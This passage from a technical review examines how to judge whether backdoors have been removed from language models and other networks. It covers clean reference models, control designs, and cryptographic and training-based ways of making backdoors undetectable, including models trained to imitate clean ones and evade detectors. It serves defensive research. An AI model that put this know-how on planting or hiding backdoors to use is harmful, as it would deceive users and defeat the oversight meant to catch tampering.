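The backdoored model without its trigger also includes the effects of fine-tuning, and in this respect it is a better stand-in for a clean reference model than the original Qwen. Alpaca's answers are of uneven quality, and the replication found that Qwen gave better answers before it was fine-tuned on them. A clean reference model would also have been fine-tuned on Alpaca, so its answers should be worse too. Using the original Qwen as the baseline would raise the expected share and make the removal look worse,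 because it would count the harm from Alpaca against the removal method.

The model's normal answers are an imperfect baseline, because the poison may also have affected prompts without the trigger. According to the replication, the backdoored model reacts to phrases similar in meaning to "Current year: 2024". If it also refused some ordinary prompts, the expected share would be too low and the removal would look better than it was. The trigger also has a meaning of its own, so a clean model that reads "Current year: 2024" might properly change its answer to a question about someone's age. Only a control fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and tested with the trigger, would account for both effects.

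The choice makes little difference to the conclusion for the backdoor vector. The fraction of normal performance restored is the share of good answers after removal divided by the expected share.

| Expected share of good answers | Restored, Llama-2 | Restored, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model without the trigger (65.63% and 73.83%) | 46% | 28% |
| 80% (invented) | 38% | 26% |
| 100% (the maximum) | 30% | 21% |

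The restored shares would return to 95 and 75 per cent only if the expected shares were as low as 32 per cent for Llama-2 and 28 per cent for Qwen. It is implausible that a clean model would perform that poorly, given how the backdoored models performed without the trigger.

In *SafeSeek*, by contrast, whether the repair looks complete depends on the baseline. The repaired Llama-3.1 had a ROUGE score of 52.7 on triggered prompts. The original model scored 50.1 on them before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the repair was complete. But the backdoored model scored 80.2 without the trigger, and compared with that, the repair recovered only about two-thirds of normal performance. The second comparison is probably more accurate. The original model scored only 30.8 without the trigger, so fine-tuning had evidently brought the model's wording much closer to the reference texts, and a clean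 model fine-tuned on the same data would presumably have learned that wording too. Even so, ROUGE is a crude measure here, since the original model scored almost 20 points higher with the trigger than without it despite having no backdoor.

### Other backdoors

The replication re-scored only the fixed-refusal backdoor. Yu and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model label sports news as "World", and one that makes it comply with harmful requests when the word "SUDO" appears. Their measures for these two backdoors have different weaknesses.

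The score for the news backdoor was the share of triggered sports articles that the model still labelled "World". Subtracting the vector reduced this from 91.9 per cent to zero for Qwen, but a model that labelled them all "Business" would also score zero. The share labelled "Sports" would show whether the model now labels the articles correctly.

For the "SUDO" backdoor, an attack counted as successful whenever the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. A repaired model that responded with nonsense would count as still backdoored, so this test can make a method look worse than it is. A reworded refusal is not a problem here, because a clean model should refuse. But the vector might also make the model refuse harmless requests, which the test would not show. It is still unknown whether the vector restores normal behaviour better for these two backdoors than for the fixed refusal.

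### Equal shares of good answers

Even a behavioural attack success rate of zero would not make a repaired model indistinguishable from a clean one, because the two models could do well on different prompts, like two classifiers with the same accuracy. The replication's author acknowledges that the rate also cannot detect a backdoor that replaces an answer that was already wrong.

Comparing the labels prompt by prompt would solve the first problem without new outputs. It would still treat all good answers as equal, though good answers to the same question can differ in content, length and tone. Cho and colleagues' FADE compares answer probabilities, so it could detect such differences. It would also register the reworded refusals without a judge or a list of phrases, because a clean model would hardly ever answer a request for a recipe with "Sorry. I can not help with that."

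## Building the clean reference model for a language model

The replication of *Backdoor Attribution* used the backdoored model's answers to prompts without the trigger as its baseline, so it didn't need to train a clean model. Two projects from 2026 trained extra models for comparison. One fine-tuned clean versions of its models without the poison, and the other trained backdoored models further on clean text. Researchers call both kinds of model "controls" but use them to answer different questions, since only the first kind was never backdoored.

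### A clean model for every configuration

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned roughly 800 backdoored versions of six instruction-following models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests. Others make it label dangerous prompts as safe, answer in a strongly negative tone, or disparage Elon Musk. The triggers include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027" and Gen-Z slang. For the Musk backdoor, any prompt about Musk is the trigger.

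The training data had three parts. The first, the poisoned examples, paired a trigger with the attacker's behaviour. The second usually repeated the same instructions without the trigger and with normal answers, so that the model would misbehave only when triggered. The third was a set of everyday instructions from Alpaca. For each configuration, Hughes and colleagues also fine-tuned a clean reference model on only the second and third parts.

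In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared the backdoored and clean models on four standard tests, without adding the triggers. On the three that cover school science and everyday reasoning, the differences were mostly close to zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the backdoored models scored from about 7.5 points below their clean counterparts to about 10 points above. According to the preprint, backdoors that suppress refusals lowered the score, while those that make answers negative raised it. So the poison had changed how the models answered ordinary questions. The average over the four tests stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean models' average, so it would have hidden most of this change.

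Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could use TruthfulQA to spot tampering. But they measured these shifts against a clean reference model, and they assume that a defender has neither such a model nor the training data. A defender who could only compare the suspect model with the original public one would also see every change caused by harmless fine-tuning.

The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak, meaning that inputs other than the trigger could more easily get past their refusals. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts. With the median token, a Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal backdoor complied with 53 per cent of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B with the backdoor for safety labels, 97 per cent of the tokens changed the label to "safe". Searching for the trigger in such a model is hopeless because almost any token works, but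 Hughes and colleagues note that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself.

Most of the backdoored models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent. The two exceptions had refusal backdoors. Without the trigger, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests and Gemma-3-12B with 45 per cent. Adding the trigger raised Gemma's rate to 79 per cent.

An attacker could try to prevent such side effects by training the model to reproduce the original model's activations and outputs on clean examples while it learns the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tested this in a further experiment. Backdoors for negative answers still worked in the models with up to 7 billion parameters, where the attack succeeded on average about 68 per cent of the time with the trigger and 3 per cent without it. The models mostly failed to learn refusal backdoors, and Llama-3.1-8B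 lost about half of its general ability.

### Training a backdoored model further on clean text

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studies whether removing one backdoor also removes others. The experiments used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, and eight backdoors. Two switch the output to French or German, two make it positive or negative, two put it entirely in capitals or lower case, and two make the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger is a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

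To insert the backdoors, they continued pretraining for 50 steps, or about 210 million tokens of educational web text. Each backdoor poisoned 1 per cent of the documents. They then removed one backdoor at a time with 20 more steps on new text. In 1 per cent of these documents, the trigger appeared but the text continued normally, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that change letter case also suppressed the French one.

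To check whether 20 more steps of training alone had weakened the French backdoor, Bouger and colleagues gave a copy of the backdoored model the same training without any triggers. Attack success did not fall for any of the backdoors, so the documents containing the other triggers must have caused the suppression.

This control isolates forgetting, but it isn't a never-backdoored model, because it started from the backdoored model and still has all eight backdoors. A large difference between it and a repaired model shows that the removal examples changed the repaired model, but not whether the repaired model now behaves like a clean one.

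The paper's internal measure has a similar limit. For each attention head and each MLP layer (the other main type of component in these models), Bouger and colleagues measured how far a removal had shifted the activations on text with a given trigger. If d_c(b′) is the average shift in component c after removing some other backdoor b′, and d_c(b) the shift after removing the backdoor b that belongs to the trigger, their distance is

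CASD = Σ_c |d_c(b′) − d_c(b)|.

Attack success for b tended to fall sharply once this distance became small enough, and the overall rank correlations between distance and attack success were about 0.7 to 0.95. The reference here is another repaired model, so a small distance means that the two removals changed the model by similar amounts in the same places, not that either made it resemble a clean model.

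A forgetting control also has to use the same training settings as the removal method. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) re-tested CROW, a removal method that trains a model's internal states to be more consistent. CROW's published learning rate was five to ten times the usual one. CROW was much less effective at ordinary rates, and plain fine-tuning on the same data at CROW's high rate also reduced attack success significantly. Much of CROW's apparent success may therefore have been forgetting. Bouger and colleagues found that removal spread more strongly to other backdoors at higher learning rates. Forgetting could contribute to that trend, so the control would have to be repeated at each rate.

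### Which examples the reference sees

Hughes and colleagues deleted the poisoned examples to make their clean models. Restoring the originals, as Xu and colleagues did with images, is better if the attacker altered examples the developer already had. If the attacker added new examples, there are no originals to restore, so deletion is right.

The Musk backdoor shows how the choice of clean training data can change whether a repair passes. Its harmless examples concern other subjects, so the clean model gets no fine-tuning on Musk and answers questions about him much as the original model did. If Hughes and colleagues had replaced the hostile answers with neutral ones, the clean model would have learned to be neutral about him. Suppose the first clean model is negative in 10 per cent of its answers about Musk and the second in 1 per cent. A repaired model that is negative in 9 per cent would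 match the first but not the second.

The replacement for a poisoned example should normally restore both the prompt and the answer. If the trigger stays in the prompt and only the answer changes, the reference model learns to ignore the trigger, as in Min and colleagues' exact purification. A good repair could then look inadequate compared with that reference model in a relearning test.

The training data for a sleeper agent also has a harmless half, such as secure code for prompts that give the year as 2023. Hughes and colleagues keep the equivalent examples in their clean models' data, and the backdoor for safety labels shows why this can be necessary. In its training data, dangerous prompts are labelled "unsafe" without the trigger and "safe" with it, while everyday prompts are always labelled "safe". Without the harmless half, the clean model would have trained only on prompts labelled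 "safe". It might then have labelled everything "safe" and looked as backdoored as the poisoned model.

For a refusal backdoor, the choice is less clear. The unpoisoned half of the dataset consists of harmful requests that the model refuses, so it gives the clean model extra refusal training. If the attacker supplied the whole dataset, the developer would not have had these refusals without the attacker. Keeping the refusals isolates the effect of the poisoned examples, because the backdoored model trained on the same refusals. But that comparison doesn't show whether the backdoored model is easier to jailbreak than an ordinary assistant. To test that, the reference should train on the Alpaca examples alone. Evaluators could train both references, since even the largest of these datasets has fewer than 3,000 examples.

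### Amount of training, starting point and seeds

Deleting the poison leaves the clean model with less data. Suppose the data contains 1,000 clean examples and 111 poisoned ones, so it is 10 per cent poison. If both models go through their data once, the clean model gets about 10 per cent fewer updates. If both get the same number of updates, the clean model sees each clean example about 11 per cent more often. Restoring the originals avoids this problem. If there are no originals, an evaluator can make up the difference with more examples from the same source as the clean data. The mismatch is probably minor at 10 per cent poison, but would matter more if half the data were poisoned.

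Both models should start from the last checkpoint before the poison entered, and the clean one should then go through the same later training. Using that checkpoint as the reference takes less compute, but Bouger and colleagues' results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, show that doing so is risky.

| MMLU score (%) | Original model | After inserting the backdoors | After 20 more steps on clean text |
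|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 62.6 | 62.8 |
| Gaperon-8B | 43.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 |

The paper's text puts all these models within 0.5 points of the original, but its tables contradict this. Comparing a repaired Qwen3-1.7B with the original would show about six points of damage, even though the 20 steps of removal had hardly changed the score. For Gaperon, the repaired model would look about six points better than a clean one.

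The drop probably comes from continued training rather than from the backdoors, as Bouger and colleagues conclude, since more than nine-tenths of the text was clean and it is hard to see why poison would raise Gaperon's score. Their argument, that all the later models share the drop, doesn't show this, because those models all descend from the backdoored one and would inherit any damage from the poison. The comparison lacks the original model trained for 50 steps on the same text without the poison.

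The original model is also the easiest reference for an attacker to match. In the experiment that trained backdoored models to hide their side effects, the models learned to imitate the original.

Measuring the noise floor takes several clean models with different seeds, but Hughes and colleagues report no repeated runs. If identical fine-tuning runs had TruthfulQA scores with a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), the difference between one backdoored and one clean model would have a standard deviation of

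2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points.

A shift of 7.5 points would then be unlikely for any single pair, but among several hundred pairs, a few would reach it by chance. With five seeds for each model, the standard deviation would fall to 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of three or four points. Reducing it to half a point would take 32 seeds for each model.

The average direction of the TruthfulQA shifts depended on the type of backdoor. This is the best evidence that the shifts are real, because averaging over many models reduces the noise. However, if many backdoored models were compared with the same clean reference, an unusually high or low score for that reference would move all the differences in the same direction.

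### Applying the removal method to the clean model

A removal method can change a model in ways unrelated to the backdoor. To separate these changes from what is left of the backdoor, an evaluator can apply the same method to the clean model. For a backdoor inserted in one phase of training and removed in the next, this gives four models to compare: the backdoored model and the clean model, each with and without removal.

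| First phase | Ordinary training in the second phase | Removal method in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| With poison | Forgetting control | Repaired model |
| Without poison | Clean reference model | Clean model plus removal |

Bouger and colleagues trained the two models in the top row, and Hughes and colleagues' clean models correspond to the lower left. A clean model with removal applied is the rarest in practice, though Xu and colleagues used one to measure how much image defences reduce accuracy.

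Suppose an evaluator tests two removal methods, A and B, and counts the good answers with and without the trigger.

| Model (invented figures) | Good answers without the trigger | Good answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 79% |
| Clean plus method A | 74% | 73% |
| Repaired with method A | 73% | 61% |
| Clean plus method B | 45% | 45% |
| Repaired with method B | 45% | 45% |

With the trigger, the model repaired with method A gives 18 points fewer good answers than the clean model. Six of those points are a side effect of the method, because the clean model lost as much when it went through the same treatment. The other 12 come from having been backdoored. One of them also appears without the trigger, so the trigger itself accounts for

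(73 − 61) − (74 − 73) = 11 points.

Without the middle comparison, the evaluator could blame all 18 points on the backdoor, or dismiss them all as damage from the repair.

Method B has removed every measurable trace of the backdoor, since the repaired model now performs exactly as well as a clean model given the same treatment, but it has also ruined the model. A method that replaced all the weights with random numbers would pass this comparison too. Comparison with the treated clean model can therefore help explain why a repaired model falls short, but the repaired model still has to match the untreated clean model to meet the standard.

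This control would have helped in a pruning experiment by Hughes and colleagues, who removed up to 90 per cent of the components or weights from their backdoored models. For backdoors that make answers negative, attack success rose from 46 per cent before pruning to between 61 and 81 per cent at the highest level of pruning, while MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. They conclude that the backdoor persisted and sometimes grew stronger. But they measured attack success by having another language model classify whether each answer was strongly negative, and it may have classified broken text that way. Pruning the clean models by the same amount and classifying their answers to the same prompts would show whether the backdoor contributed to the attack success.

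The subtraction assumes that a method does the same incidental damage to a clean model as to a backdoored one, which isn't always true. Mozafari and colleagues' method, CUTS, stops once attack success is 1 per cent or less, so on a clean model it might stop immediately and do no damage. In that case, the evaluator should run it on the clean model for as long as it ran on the backdoored one. A method that reconstructs the trigger is harder to control for, because a clean model has no trigger and the method may reconstruct a harmless pattern instead.

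### When the clean model is part of the repair

Some removal methods use a clean model as an ingredient. Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, consider a user who pays an outside company to fine-tune a model and gets back one with a backdoor. The user still has the clean training data but lacks the computing power to repeat the whole job. Lethe fine-tunes a second copy of the original model on about a tenth of that data, updating only a small set of added weights, and merges it with the backdoored model. If θ_b is the backdoored model's weights, θ_c the clean model's and φ the angle between them, the merged weights are

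θ = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] · θ_b + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] · θ_c.

This is the backdoored model at t = 0 and the clean one at t = 1. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In a Llama-2 that classifies the emotion in tweets, Lethe reduced the attack success rate of a backdoor with several trigger words from 100 to 3.1 per cent, and accuracy rose from 91.3 to 93.0 per cent.

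Chen and colleagues judge Lethe by attack success and accuracy. If an evaluator instead measured how closely the merged model resembled a clean one, using θ_c as the reference would bias the result, because θ_c is part of the merge. Raising t makes the merged model more like θ_c whether or not it keeps anything useful from the backdoored model, and at t = 1 the two are identical. The reference should be a separate model, trained on all the clean data with a different seed. The evaluator should also report how well θ_c does alone, since a user who already has θ_c would benefit from the merged model only if it did the task better.

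A clean model can also add skills that look like an effect of removing the backdoor. BadEdit, an attack that changes a small part of a model's weights, left the emotion classifier 73.5 per cent accurate, and Lethe raised its accuracy to 84.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that such gains come from neutralising the backdoor. But the clean model had just trained on the same task, and ordinary fine-tuning on clean data raised accuracy to 94.4 per cent. Applying Lethe to the model as it was before the BadEdit attack would show how much of the gain came from the extra training.

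Applying Lethe to two never-backdoored emotion classifiers changed accuracy from 92.4 to 92.7 per cent in one and from 91.6 to 91.0 per cent in the other. This is only half of the clean-plus-removal control, because it covers only ordinary inputs. It shows that Lethe does little harm to a model that has no backdoor, but it can't explain errors on triggered inputs.

Li and Kim avoid the conflict by using no outside clean model in the repair. They make six pairs of models from the suspect one. In each pair, one model learns a new, known backdoor and the other trains only on clean examples. The difference between their weights is

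Δ_i = θ_i(poisoned) − θ_i(clean).

If the suspect model already had a backdoor, both models in the pair inherit it, so it should largely cancel out. The remaining differences should show where this model stores new backdoors. Li and Kim look for parts of the MLP layers that change strongly, and in the same direction, across the six pairs. They reset those parts in the suspect model and fine-tune it on 200 clean examples. This reduced the average attack success rate of refusal backdoors in Llama-2-7B from 82.0 to 6.7 per cent, though it was still 26.5 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter version.

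The pairs are not perfectly matched, because the poisoned model trains on 500 clean and 500 poisoned examples, while the clean model trains on only the 500 clean ones. Each difference between the two therefore includes some of the effect of extra training. Using six different backdoors doesn't average this effect out, because all six poisoned models get the extra training. Training each clean model on another 500 clean examples would remove most of the problem.

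Li and Kim still use a clean model to judge the results. It scored 6.27 on MT-Bench, which measures conversation quality, compared with 3.52 for a backdoored Llama-2-7B and 5.68 for the repaired one. The repair did not use the clean model, so the repaired model was not trained to resemble it. However, plain fine-tuning scored 5.76 and left attack success at 60 per cent. The fine-tuning at the end of Li and Kim's method may therefore explain the better conversation, while resetting the selected parts may explain the removal of the backdoor.

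### Poison in pretraining

A clean twin is practical to train when the poison entered during fine-tuning. If the poison was in the pretraining data, an exact twin requires pretraining the model again. Gaperon's developers deliberately put French and German backdoors into its original pretraining data. Bouger and colleagues found that removing either one from the 8-billion-parameter version also removed the other. But they had no Gaperon without those backdoors, so they could not test how close the result came to a never-backdoored model. After a real attack on web data, even pretraining again could produce another backdoored model if some of the poison remained undiscovered.

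An evaluator can answer some questions without a clean reference model. Almost no clean model would continue an ordinary text with "MY NAME IS BOB", so the evaluator can safely assume that the clean rate is near zero. The clean rate does matter for the backdoor that makes text positive, because some ordinary text is positive anyway, and for side effects such as the shifts on TruthfulQA.

An earlier checkpoint of the same model can substitute for the clean reference if the poison entered late in training and the developer knows when. The evaluator can test how that checkpoint responds to the trigger, or continue training it on clean data to approximate the model that would have resulted without the poison. The second option takes as much computation as the part of training that has to be repeated. In Gaperon, the poison was spread throughout pretraining, so any checkpoint from before the first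 poisoned document would hardly have been trained.

Another option is to train two small models, one with the poison and one without. Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that a well-funded laboratory could train such pairs. Since the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depended on model size, a small pair can probably show whether a given set of poison creates a backdoor. Whether other results carry over to a larger model is less clear. In *ToxScreen*, attack success for the strongest refusal backdoor was 38 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, 82 per cent in the 8-billion one and 40 per cent in the 70-billion one. For the safety labels, the figures were 100, 15 and 96 per cent. These models belong to different Llama releases, and Hughes and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights in the largest, so size may not be the cause. But an evaluator who trained only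 the smallest model would have predicted the 8-billion one's results badly in both cases. A small pair is therefore better for checking whether a removal method works at all than for predicting what a large clean model would answer.

The third substitute is to plant a known backdoor in the large suspect model and then remove it. The reference is the same suspect model after the same extra training without the planted poison, which makes the comparison fair and takes little compute to build. An evaluator can then test a removal method at full size, including side effects and relearning. The reference may still contain the attacker's backdoor, though, so success in removing the planted backdoor is only indirect evidence that the method would remove the attacker's.

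Bouger and colleagues hope to strengthen that evidence. They propose that developers plant backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, so that any unknown backdoors disappear too. Their Gaperon results offer some support, because removing the backdoor for lower-case text, which they had added after pretraining, also weakened the French and German ones. But in all the models, the two backdoors with a fixed sentence largely survived the removal of other kinds. Most of the triggers were also sequences of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any such sequence. When Bouger and colleagues changed the trigger for positive text to ten owl emojis in a row, removing that backdoor still noticeably affected the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on it.

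Li and Kim's results suggest that the planted backdoor should produce the same kind of behaviour as the suspected one. To decide which parts of Llama-2-7B to reset, they used planted backdoors that make answers hostile. Resetting those parts reduced the attack success of another backdoor that produces hostile answers, with a different arrangement of triggers, from 60 to 5 per cent. When they reset the same parts in a model with a backdoor that causes refusals, attack success fell only from about 99 to 84 per cent.

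## Backdoors that already pass every efficient test

Tests of backdoor removal compare a repaired model with a clean one, so they are informative only if they would have found a difference before the repair. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no efficient test can find one. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. A dishonest company can deliver a backdoored model that the bank cannot tell from an honestly trained one, because only the company has the secret key that activates the backdoor. A removal method that did nothing to this model would pass all the bank's tests.

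### Computational indistinguishability

Two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient program can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. Let h be an honestly trained model, h̃ a backdoored one, and T a program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The program's advantage is

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]|.

If T flags 52 per cent of backdoored models and 50 per cent of never-backdoored ones, its advantage is 0.02. The definition requires every efficient program's advantage to become negligible as n, roughly the length of the key, grows. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fraction of this form. Trying every key is not efficient, because each additional bit doubles the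 work. A computer that tried a trillion 128-bit keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

The (ε, δ) definition of unlearning must hold against every test, however long it takes, whereas this one must hold only against efficient tests. This definition therefore relies, as modern cryptography does, on the assumption that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. It also depends on whether the tester sees only the model's answers (black-box) or its weights as well (white-box).

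### Triggers that only the key holder can make

The black-box result applies to any model. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the company can sign any message with a secret key and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Nobody can efficiently forge a signature without the secret key. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

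The company adds a signature check to the honest model h. The new model reads every input as a message w, a single bit y and a string σ:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

Suppose an output of +1 approves a loan. The company sets y to 0, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into unimportant parts of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits. The two models give the same answer on every input without a valid signature. An efficient tester without the signing key has a negligible chance of finding a valid signature, and therefore of telling the models apart by querying them.

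The model contains only the public key, so even someone who reads all the weights cannot activate the backdoor. Seeing activated inputs doesn't help them make new ones either, whereas anyone who has seen a white-square trigger on one photograph can paint it on another. But a white-box tester may well notice the signature check.

Fine-tuning would not necessarily remove this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but its gradient is zero for every loss, which means gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. But a defender who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it never changed, which would be suspicious.

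### Hiding the backdoor in random weights

To hide a backdoor from white-box testers too, Goldwasser and colleagues used a much simpler kind of model. Their main example is random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign(Σ_i w_i · cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i))).

The vectors g_i and numbers b_i are random and stay fixed, while training sets the output weights w_i. An honest company draws each g_i from a Gaussian distribution. A dishonest company draws it from a distribution that looks Gaussian but makes ⟨g_i, k⟩ always close to a whole number plus a half, for a secret vector k. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and so reverses the model's answer. The company follows the prescribed training procedure on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers.

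Distinguishing these vectors from honestly generated ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. If these problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, an efficient tester cannot detect the backdoor even with access to all the weights and training data. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, another common type of unit, under a different assumption.

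This white-box result applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. The key k is also easy to steal, since anyone who sees an input before and after it is changed to activate the backdoor can subtract one from the other to get k.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key to the lattice construction may not be worth stealing, because an efficient attacker without it can find stronger adversarial examples than the company can with it. In their own construction, the key provably gives the company an advantage. It works for deep networks, with some restrictions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much,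 and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The company generates the first layer together with a secret vector z so that, for any input x, the model gives almost the same output for x and x + z. This lets the company disguise one input as another. Without z, nobody can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

Even unlimited computing power hardly helps a tester detect this backdoor. Any test's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, or about 0.1 if the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold. The backdoored models therefore satisfy the (ε, δ) definition before any removal is attempted, with ε = 0 and δ equal to that bound. This is possible because an exhaustive search would find such pairs of inputs in honestly trained models too, though only the dishonest company knows a pair in advance.

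### What the tester knows

A claim that a model is indistinguishable from a clean one is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tester. The table shows which testers can tell an untouched backdoored model from a clean one.

| What the tester has | Signature backdoor | Random Fourier features | Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and ordinary computing power | No | No | Hardly |
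| Weights and ordinary computing power | Probably | No | Hardly |
| Weights and unlimited computing power | Yes | Yes, with enough features | Hardly |
| The key | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tester who has the key can easily tell a backdoored model from an honest one. For the first two backdoors, the tester uses the key to try to reverse the decisions on 100 loan applications. The backdoored model reverses its decision every time, whereas an honest model was not built to respond to the company's key. For Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, the tester adds z to 100 inputs. This hardly changes the backdoored model's outputs, but it should change an honest model's outputs much more.

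Without the key, comparing models after a repair doesn't help either. Suppose the bank applies an efficient removal method U to a model h̃ whose backdoor is undetectable from the weights. If an efficient tester could distinguish U(h̃) from U(h), where h is a clean model, then applying U and running that tester would efficiently distinguish h̃ from h, which the theorem rules out. The repaired model will therefore match a clean model put through U on any efficient test, whether or not the backdoor is gone. This comparison is still useful for ordinary backdoors.

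Researchers can reply that they can test with the backdoor's key because they planted the backdoor themselves. This is a good reply if they only want to know whether a method has removed a particular planted backdoor. For example, testing with the real tag showed that the sleeper agents' backdoor had survived adversarial training.

The reply is less helpful to the bank, which has to infer from the researchers' results that the method will also remove a backdoor the bank doesn't know about. For that inference to hold, the method must at least have worked without the key. If researchers use the trigger to choose a method's settings, as Yu and colleagues did when they picked the best layer for their backdoor vector, their results apply only to defenders who could do the same. The planted backdoor must also resemble the unknown one. Removing a backdoor triggered by a white square is little evidence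 that a method can remove one triggered by a valid signature, because a method that first reconstructs the trigger could find the square but could not forge a signature.

### Language models and poisoned data

Theoretical results also exist for language models, but none yet provides a practical backdoor that is undetectable from the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for rewriting a program so that its code hides how it works. The technique is far too slow for practical use. The construction also requires even honest models to contain obfuscated circuits, so the theorem does not apply to language models as companies now train them.

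Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. No efficient tester can find an input that activates the backdoor, even with access to the weights, so the input searches from earlier sections would fail. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that the construction is not fully undetectable to white-box testers, who might still recognise that something is there by inspecting the weights. Two papers from 2026, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, bring the theory closer to practice for images by extending it to pre-trained classifiers.

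In all these constructions, the attacker controls more than the training data. Most of the backdoors in the earlier sections came from poisoned data, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such backdoors cannot have the same protection if the attacker's secret enters training only through the labels. Poisoning teaches the model a rule for which inputs are triggers, so the training procedure is an efficient way to learn that rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure, so the defender can learn any rule that the model can.

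Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, an input was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. In the other, an input was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker and defender each trained a model on the same number of examples.

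| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the weighted sum, the attackers' models still classified 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which may be the hardest thing to get. Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find them by searching the backdoored model, using triggers made up of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, this worked almost as well as starting with the examples. With three to eight, it usually needed about three times as many examples, and with ten it mostly failed. The theorem also covers only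 working out the attacker's rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. It shows that poisoning through labels cannot keep the rule secret from a defender who has enough examples, but a defender with none could still miss the backdoor.

### Backdoored models trained to imitate clean ones

In practice, attackers try to evade particular detectors instead of every efficient test. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that most work of this kind adds a penalty to the training loss to keep the backdoored network close to a clean one, for example by limiting the difference between their output scores. The paper's experiments show that an attacker may not need the penalty.

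Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, and varied only how intensively the model trained on the poisoned data. Conservative training used less poisoned data and a lower learning rate than usual, and stopped once attack success reached 70 per cent. Aggressive training used a higher learning rate and continued for 200 epochs. Each approach made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. On one dataset, the accuracy of a detector that examines weight statistics fell from 100 per cent to zero.

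However, a backdoored model can evade a detector without resembling a clean model. Aggressive training moved the weights much further from a clean model's than ordinary training did. The detector failed because the backdoored models it was trained on used ordinary settings, and the aggressively trained weights looked different from both those models' weights and clean ones. Adding aggressively trained models to its training data might well fix that.

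Hughes and colleagues went further by training backdoored models to match clean activations, though this mostly failed for refusal backdoors. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that, in a benchmark that included such a model, some methods could flag poisoned models but none could reliably reveal the backdoor.

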